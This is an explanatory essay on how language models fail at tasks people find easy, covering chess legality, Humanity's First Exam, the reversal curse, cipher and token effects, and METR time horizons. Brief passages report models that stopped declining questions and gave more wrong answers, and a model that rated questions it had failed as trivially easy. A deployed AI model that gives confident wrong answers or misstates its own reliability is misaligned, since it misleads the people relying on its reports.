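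A language model can solve chess puzzles quite skilfully and still give illegal moves, whereas a person who solves them at the same level knows how the pieces move. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles, for an estimated rating of 1790, but answered 12.7% of them with an illegal move.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested whether such failures depend on how familiar a position is. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 500 positions of each of three kinds:

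- well-known positions, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- new positions, reached by 20 random legal moves from the start of a game;
- strange positions, with pieces scattered at random in ways that would almost never arise in play.

The models played worse and chose illegal moves more often as the positions became less familiar, although the rules are the same in all three kinds of position. In the strange positions, models with little or no reasoning did no better than a program that picks legal moves at random. Reasoning helped, but each reasoning token brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions.

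A model can score no better than random play even if its legal moves are better on average than the random program's, because the score also penalizes illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The random program makes only legal moves, so it never receives this penalty. If a model's legal moves lose 200 on average and a fifth of its moves are illegal, its average loss is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 360.

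Complete games are a harder test because the model has to keep track of the board. *ChessBench* (2026), which the chatbot Claude wrote in July, summarizes a benchmark's results. It gives ratings and a coherence score, which is the share of moves that were legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. Since neither share can exceed 1, the share of games with an illegal move is at most 1 minus the score.

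| Model | Rating | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 0.810 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 0.890 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 0.915 | 8.5% |

Most of the gap between these models and strong players must come from poor legal moves. The summary attributes the low ratings to illegal moves, but its own figures don't support this. The model with the highest rating was the least coherent of the three. Under the usual rating formula, forfeiting 8.5% of games would lower GPT-5.4's rating by about 30 points, and forfeiting 19% would lower Gemini's by about 80. The results predate the newest models.

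Judged by its rating alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like an ordinary weak player, although ratings from different sources aren't interchangeable. A person at that level also blunders often, but rarely makes an illegal move. *ChessBench* asserts that people's coherence is close to 1 without measuring it. Online games can't provide that measurement, because chess sites don't accept illegal moves. Beginners sometimes overlook a check, but anyone who knows the rules can see that a pawn is blocking a bishop.

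People can see this partly because they have a board in front of them. Pleiss and colleagues gave the models each position as a line of letters and numbers, and a person playing from that line would probably make illegal moves too. It would be fairer to give people and models the same text, but none of these studies did.

The format of game records may also explain why the models find it hard to keep track of the board. A record lists the moves but not the position after each one, because a reader can follow along on a board. People who write about chess seldom write the position down because it is obvious to them, so a model has to work it out. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* reports a single game against o4-mini, in which the model played almost perfectly for 15 moves and then lost track of the board.

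A network can still learn to follow a game from text. The chess networks of Zhang and colleagues played competently after learning from written moves alone, although they had five attempts at each move, which would have hidden occasional illegal ones. These networks had only about 50 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model, so the difficulty for general-purpose models probably comes from what they are trained on rather than from predicting text as such.

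AI models also produce illegal chess positions when they write programs. For *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to write an app for practising three chess endgames. The models could code a working board, but the most common reason they failed was that they set up impossible positions on it. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The app had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. Mineault and colleagues call this kind of mistake "alien" because even a novice programmer would check that the app could be used for practice.

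### What carries over to language

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because Go has exact rules, a single measure of success and an unlimited supply of new games. Most uses of language lack all three. No rule determines which of two essays is better, so developers rely on the judgment of people, or of models that learned from people. Training on checkable rewards in mathematics and code comes closest to self-play, but even Olmo 3 RL-Zero starts from a base model that has already learned from human writing.

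AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel to today's reasoning models because it learned from human games first and then improved through reinforcement learning. It beat top professionals 60 games to none, but lost to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11. Zero was larger, and Master used hand-designed features, so the result doesn't show how much learning from human games held Master back. There is no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero for language, so there is no direct way to measure how much of a language model's strengths and blind spots come from people.

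The weakness in Go programs is more likely to have a counterpart in language models, because it requires only that some situations rarely come up in training, which is true of any system. It doesn't depend on exact rules or a single score. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they take their success as a sign that many other systems are vulnerable. They also acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually fragile. Only attacks on strong systems in other fields can settle the question.

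## Failures on tasks that people find easy

Language models also fail at tasks that look trivial to people. To find such failures, researchers write tasks that almost anyone could do and keep the ones that models get wrong. A Google DeepMind team did this for *Humanity's First Exam*, a test released in November 2026. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that aren't steaming. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

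### How the exam works

The researchers built the exam in four steps:

1. They wrote new questions that each tested one basic skill, such as counting objects or following a rule. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge and embarrassing for a model to fail.
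2. They wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each variant also had to defeat at least one model, now from a panel of seven. This gave 315 families, each with an original question and four variants.
3. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, but no calculator or web search. The researchers dropped every family whose original question fewer than three people solved, which left 251.
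4. They checked the rest for ambiguity and wrong answer keys, dropped another 115 families and removed one variant from each of the others.

The final exam has 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions in all. About 58% of them come with a picture.

The researchers tested 18 models, which answered every question six times without tools. A model's single-try score is the share of its answers that were right. The strict score estimates how often it would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. If c of the six answers to a question were right, the chance that four drawn at random from the six are all right is

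C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 answers cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | Single try | At least one success in four tries | Four successes in four tries | Strict score (16 of 16) |
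|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

A model that failed at random 1% of the time would get all 16 answers to a question right, as the strict score requires, only 85% of the time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were random, its strict score would be about 70%. It reached 92.4% because its failures are concentrated in the roughly 2% of questions that it nearly always gets wrong, so extra tries hardly help it. On average across the 18 models, only about half of the shortfall on the strict score comes from questions that a model always failed, and the rest comes from questions that it sometimes got right.

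A question that a strong model always fails may also have a wrong answer key. When the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, it flagged about 3% as possibly correct. That share is small overall, but a single faulty key would account for six of GPT-6.2 Astra's roughly 73 wrong answers.

The failures are also specific to individual questions. A model that fails one of the four questions in a family is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others, although all four test the same skill. Different models, however, tend to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions. The cause is therefore often a detail of a particular picture or wording that causes many models to fail, rather than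 a missing skill.

### Do people and models find opposite things hard?

The order of difficulty seems to be reversed for people. On the 315 original questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). Model accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics and symbols down to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower types of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

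The way the researchers chose the questions could have produced much of this reversal. Suppose people solve 95% of easy questions and 70% of tricky ones, in both logic and pictures, while models fail even easy picture questions but only tricky logic questions. An exam made of questions that models fail can then fill its picture section with easy questions, but its logic questions must all be tricky. People will score 95% on pictures and 70% on logic, although they find the two subjects equally hard. Newer models that have learned to solve the tricky logic questions will score higher on logic than on pictures.

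The human and model accuracies also come from different sets of questions. People answered all 315 original questions, while the models' figures cover only the 136 that survived the later checks. This probably isn't the main cause of the reversal, because the five models used to choose the questions showed the same order of accuracy across the broad categories on all 315. However, the selection affected those models most.

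Within the final exam, how hard a question was for people didn't predict how hard it was for models. Models got 89% of the original questions right when all four people had solved them, and 93% when three had. This comparison is weak too, because the researchers had already removed the questions that people found hard, and four people are too few to distinguish a question that 85% of people can solve from one that 95% can.

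The questions weren't trivial for people either. On the 136 original questions in the final exam, people answered 90.8% correctly, which is below the single-try scores of the top 12 models. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved. If people's true accuracy on every question were 85%, this rule alone would raise their measured accuracy to about 90%.

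Nobody asked people to answer four versions of a question four times each. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent, would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. The strict score therefore compares models with perfect consistency rather than with human performance. It is still useful to a company that wants to automate a task, since a program may repeat the task thousands of times with nobody checking.

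The exam shows that the leading models of late 2026 still fail some questions, mostly about pictures, that most people answer correctly in about a minute. The newest models didn't influence the choice of questions, since 16 of the 18 came out after the questions had been collected. But because the exam consists of questions that earlier models failed, it can't show how often models fail easy tasks in general, or whether tasks that are hard for people are easy for models and vice versa.

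To measure how rare it is for models to fail tasks that people find easy, researchers would need questions chosen without looking at any model's answers, such as a random sample of everyday requests. The same people and models would have to answer every question several times. The sample would include easy tasks that models always get right, as well as questions that people fail and models pass, because the questions would not have been chosen to expose model failures.

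McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Embers of Autoregression* that tests written for people mainly catch the mistakes people tend to make, so a model can look more human-like than it is. They recommend predicting which tasks a model's training should make hard for it, testing those predictions, and only then comparing the results with people's.

### Reading images

An AI judge sorted the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* by cause, and a second judge chose the same cause 84% of the time. Errors in reading a picture made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A good part of that 73% is due to the exam's content, since 58% of its questions have pictures.

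A likely cause is the way models take in images. A separate image encoder usually converts the picture into lists of numbers before the language model can use it. If the encoder doesn't preserve the difference between one key and two overlapping keys on a ring, the language model can't recover that difference by reasoning. Partly hidden objects played a role in 16% of the cases where a model failed a question.

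If this is right, longer reasoning should help much more with text than with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its strict score on mathematics and symbols from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over all 18 models, extra reasoning improved object counting by 1.9 percentage points, the smallest gain of any task type.

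The encoder might instead preserve the detail while the language model fails to use it, and longer reasoning might not fix that either. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier to count the objects from the encoder's output alone. If the classifier succeeded where the full model failed, the encoder's output must have contained the information.

The weakness is shrinking, whatever its cause. Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 30.5% on vision, while its successor Fable 5.2 scored 62.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. Other visual tasks may take longer. In July, the blogger John August (2026) informally tested leading models on jigsaw puzzles for several hours and found them "shockingly bad".

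### Likely answers and familiar riddles

McCoy and colleagues trace another group of failures to next-word prediction. A model that learns to predict text learns which words are common, and this can skew its answers even when a task has only one right answer. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% of the time when there were 29, a number that appears less often in ordinary text.

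Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well the input fits the answer, and the second is how common the answer is. If a model's imperfect reading of the list makes 29 three times as plausible as 30, but 30 is ten times as common in text, the model will favour 30 by about 3.3 to 1. If it could read the list perfectly, the first factor would be zero for 30, however common that number is. So this kind of error requires both an uncertain reading and a wrong answer common enough to outweigh the evidence for the right one.

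McCoy and colleagues found the same effect with simple ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 also did better when the cipher was more common. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into one about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

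GPT-4 was much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, although the arithmetic was identical. Its difficulty ratings also didn't reflect which tasks were hard for it. McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had answered incorrectly, on a scale from 1 to 10, and it rated each one 1.

These results are old, since GPT-4 is many generations behind current models. Early reasoning models did better but still showed the pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones in the original tests, but it did worse on the rare ones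 when the tasks were harder. For instance, when all the words began with the same letter, it was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into normal order.

The length of o1's reasoning varied with difficulty, as DeepSeek-R1's did. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the rarer task of using second letters.

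Current models seem to rely on reasoning in a similar way. On the mathematics and symbol questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra had a strict score of 98.3% at its highest reasoning effort but 57.2% at low effort. The exam didn't compare likely answers with unlikely ones, so the results don't show whether common words still interfere at low effort or whether the model makes more mistakes of every kind.

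Models can get an easy question wrong when it closely resembles a familiar one. In a well-known riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the question is changed so that the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough, but a model that responds to the familiar opening may still list the seven. Several models made the same kind of mistake on the altered Monty Hall problem.

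Recent models still make this mistake, but rarely. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which was written to find such failures, 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. These were less than 1% of all answers.

### Letters inside tokens

A model receives text as tokens rather than letters. The word "bookkeeper" might reach it as two tokens, "book" and "keeper", each just an entry in a list of tokens. A person can count the e's by looking at the word, but the model needs to have learned from other text how each token is spelled.

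Tokens may also explain some odd results in arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers written in different ways. It was right 46% of the time when the numbers were in digits, 39% when they were in lowercase words and 17% when the words were in alternating lowercase and capital letters. Alternating capitals break words into unusual fragments, which the model has less experience with. But text written this way is also rare, which could itself explain the lower accuracy, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

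A reasoning model can get around the problem by first writing the word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter a separate token. This fits the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, in which high reasoning effort raised the strict score by an average of 26 percentage points over low effort on tasks that involved reordering, reversing or editing strings. Slips in simple text procedures now come mostly from small models, which made 111 of the 132 that the judge found. Splitting words into tokens can't explain 42 of the 132, in which the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

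### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this. The researchers invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 versions of each, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then tested whether the model could give the description when asked about the name, and the name when asked about the description.

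| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts in both orders. But models easily reversed a fact when it was in the prompt, so they could handle the relation.

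Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation in which training penalizes the model for failing to predict the description from the name, and the resulting correction changes what the model associates with the name. This step doesn't require the model to predict the name from the description, so the model need not store the reverse link.

Later experiments support the idea that the training task causes this failure. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

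The gap was smaller for real facts, which often appear in both orders on the web. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. Llama base models, which had no training to refuse, showed a similar gap, which suggests that GPT-4's gap was not simply due to refusals to give information about private individuals.

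In newer models, the failure has become a modest disadvantage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones. The models could recognise the right answer, so they must have stored some link in both directions but had trouble recalling it. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and these figures don't show how large the gap is in its successors.

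### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch using only solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wanted to show how training data can cause failures on easy tasks.

A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence. The first 16 tokens gave the starting board, each later token was a tile to move, and a full stop marked the end. The model learned to predict the next token in these sentences. It then solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made the same moves as the algorithm.

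But the model failed on a board that was one move from the solution. It made several unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The model failed on easy boards because of the choice of training boards. The puzzle has more than 10 trillion possible arrangements, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A million random boards would probably include none of these easy ones, so the model never learned to solve them.

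Yet every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, so the model was trained on that last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. A person who knows the last move can make it regardless of how the board reached that position. The model seems to have learned what usually comes next at each point in a solution, rather than a rule that depends only on where the tiles are.

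Bhatia's model was trained on no human data, so a model can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard without copying people. Imitating any source that rarely includes the easy cases is enough. Some human writing may leave them out, as chess records do when they omit the board position. Bhatia's model is far simpler than commercial models, which learn from much more varied data, so it shows how such gaps can arise but not how common they are.

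The blog post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* discusses mistakes that models of early 2025 made on a sliding puzzle and other simple tasks. The post predicts that training on these tasks would fix the mistakes. But it argues that if everything else the models have learned doesn't carry over to such simple tasks, it is doubtful that this kind of system can handle any new kind of reasoning.

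Bhatia's experiment demonstrates that skill at hard tasks doesn't guarantee skill at easy ones. But failure on easy tasks has not turned out to mean that a model can't reason about new ones. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, while models of the same period still miscount objects in pictures.

### Which of these failures do people share?

McCoy and colleagues suspect that people share most of the tendencies they found in GPT-4, but to a lesser degree. They didn't give people the same tasks, so they base the comparison on other evidence.

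People often answer the familiar version of a question. During the development of *Humanity's First Exam*, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. This closely resembles a model's mistake on an altered riddle. In both cases, as in the Stroop test, a strong habit overrides what the task requires.

People also correct unlikely sentences without noticing. McCoy and colleagues cite research in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the candle had gone to the daughter. They expect that people decoding a cipher would change "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own", as the models did. Irrelevant content also affects people's answers to everyday reasoning problems. But people can probably ignore how likely an answer is when they have a reliable procedure to follow. It is hard to imagine someone counting 29 letters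 one by one and then answering 30 because it is the more common number.

People and models can make similar mistakes with letters for different reasons. Three of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence for the exam. They could have seen every letter by checking the sentence again, while a model that receives whole words as tokens has to remember how those words are spelled.

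The models' difficulty with reversal has only a partial counterpart in people. People are slower to recite the alphabet backwards, and psychologists have found that lists are harder to recall in reverse order. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as large as a drop from 96.7% to 0.1%. The smaller gap in GPT-5 is closer to human memory, since people also recognise names that they can't recall.

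Errors in reading pictures are the least human-like of the models' common failures. People also miscount crowded objects, but they scored higher on vision than on any other category in the exam. They can also check a count by looking again and pointing to each object, whereas longer reasoning barely improved the models' counting.

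## Does human difficulty predict model difficulty in real work?

An exam made of questions that models fail can't show whether models struggle more with ordinary tasks that people find harder. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then checks how often models succeed at tasks of each length.

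### Timing tasks on people

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

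Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time. Each model tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

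For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In a follow-up, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on these tasks was about 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed as follows:

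| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

### How closely success follows human time

The logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates, a correlation of about −0.9. On the ARC puzzles, the correlation between people's and models' success rates was only about 0.3.

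Part of the correlation's strength comes from the wide range of task lengths. The longest tasks took people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any solver will find it easier to pick a file name than to finish a day-long project. Model success also dropped abruptly at tasks that took people around one minute, where one collection of tasks ended and another began, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the collections.

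Among tasks of similar length, human time predicts a model's success much less well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the relation was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task in that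 range that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for a model. This mainly affects the estimates for older models, whose time horizons fell within that range. They warn that there could be similar flat stretches among longer tasks.

Success may also fall with task length because longer tasks give a model more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that this risk is the same for every minute a human would need to do the work. The model's chance of success would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount, called the half-life. With a half-life of two hours, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Success would correlate strongly with human time even if the model failed on completely different steps from the ones people find hard.

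A constant failure rate can't be the whole explanation. It implies that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth. We would expect a gap in this direction if tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for models, as GPT-5's results also suggest. So METR's data show that long tasks are harder for both people and models, but the data are weaker evidence that the same steps are hard for both.

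### Which people set the clock?

Human time also depends on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software tasks to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes, so a model with a two-hour horizon is roughly as capable as a newcomer, rather than an experienced employee.

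METR also measures a task's length using only the people who succeed at it, a choice that *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* criticises. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If only a third of people finish a task, and they take an hour, it counts as a one-hour task, just like a task that everyone finishes in an hour. METR's follow-up adjusts for success rates where it has them, which would make the harder task three hours long. It didn't adjust the original software tasks, because many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models.

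These problems matter more as models improve, because few people have completed the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. We can't tell from this rate whether models and people find the same things hard, because it could continue while models still fail at some tasks that take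 people a minute.

### Beyond software

METR's follow-up used existing benchmarks to compare horizons in other fields. In early 2025, the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, but their horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter. An on-screen task that took a person two minutes was therefore about as hard for a model as a programming task that took a person one to three hours. Models have since become much better at using computers, but the comparison shows how much the order of difficulty can differ between people and models when the tasks come from more than one field.

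Other plausible measures of difficulty also predicted success weakly or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour, a small drop given how much longer the videos were. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the amount a client paid was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 could do the job. Those jobs also involved software, so the strong result on METR's tasks may not extend even to all programming work.

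The broadest test, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers office work. Its more than 6,000 tasks come from the US government's catalogue of occupations and exclude purely physical work. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer from 41 models without edits, and estimated how long each task would take a person.

Workers accepted 60% of the answers, and the acceptance rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the researchers fitted METR's data. Starting from a 60% success rate, making a task ten times as long would lower the rate to 53% with the workers' slope and 34% with METR's. In half of the 22 job families, including law and healthcare, acceptance had no clear relation with human time.

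The relation between task length and success in office work is too weak, by METR's standard, for a time horizon to mean much. METR excludes a benchmark if most models have a slope (β) below 0.25 per doubling of task length, and the slope for office work is equivalent to about 0.08. The curve is so flat that raising the success rate by 2 percentage points would double the length of task that models complete 60% of the time.

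Several features of the study could have made the relation look flatter than it is. The workers estimated the task times, although Mertens and colleagues calculate that these estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. The tasks also included all the information needed, and the models were told to answer in at most 700 words. In a real two-day project, much of the difficulty may be in finding the information and keeping a long piece of work consistent.

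The way the two studies scored answers may matter too. A program checks whether models succeed at METR's tasks, while the office workers had to notice mistakes themselves. If they missed more mistakes in answers to long, complicated tasks, the relation would look flatter. To separate these explanations, researchers could time people as they complete a sample of the office tasks, then check the models' answers against theirs.

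### When an easy task isn't a safe one

Someone deciding whether to give a task to a model needs to know both whether models do worse on harder tasks on average and whether a task that looks easy is safe to hand over. Three studies of models now long out of date suggested that easy-looking tasks often weren't safe to hand over.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested older GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography questions. The models made more mistakes on questions people considered harder. But even on the easiest questions, people could rely neither on the models to be right nor on themselves to spot the errors. The larger, more heavily trained models declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead.

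These errors are compatible with METR's results, because tasks can rank in the same order of difficulty for models and people even if models still fail some of the easiest ones. With a β of 0.6, a model would fail about 2% of tasks a hundred times shorter than its horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, those tasks take a person 24 minutes.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form expectations about what a model can do. They collected almost 19,000 examples of how people who saw an answer to one question changed their prediction about another. People generalised in ways that work for other people, such as assuming that someone who can solve a hard physics problem can probably solve an easy one. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions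 people chose to give it, because its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with access completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. On another task that seemed about as difficult, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without access.

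The researchers chose that last task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. It also measured consultants working with a model, not the model alone. Still, it showed that the consultants couldn't use their own sense of difficulty to tell when the model would mislead them.

Later results suggest that failures on easy-looking tasks have become rarer but haven't disappeared. The leading models now answer more than 90% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, and many of the remaining failures recur every time. Nguyen and Fithian also found consistent results on METR's longer tasks. When an AI system tried the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a standard statistical model of METR's data. A manager can therefore learn more from testing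 a model several times on the actual task than from judging how hard the task looks.

### Does training on checkable rewards change the profile?

One explanation for these mismatches is that the newest stage of training uses checkable rewards, which can reinforce whatever works, even on problems that people can neither solve nor judge. Human examples and ratings give a model little guidance on such problems. With checkable rewards, how much the model improves depends on whether someone can build a cheap, reliable checker and whether the model succeeds often enough to learn, rather than directly on how hard people find the task.

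If this account is right, models should improve fastest in mathematics and programming, and more slowly where success is vague or takes years to confirm, even if people find the work easy. Progress in mathematics fits this prediction, since in a few years models went from solving school word problems to solving major open problems.

METR's November update gives some evidence for the other half of the prediction. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Designing a good evaluation is hard for people too, so this alone doesn't show that the order of difficulty differs between models and people. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is more informative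 because it compares the two on the same task.

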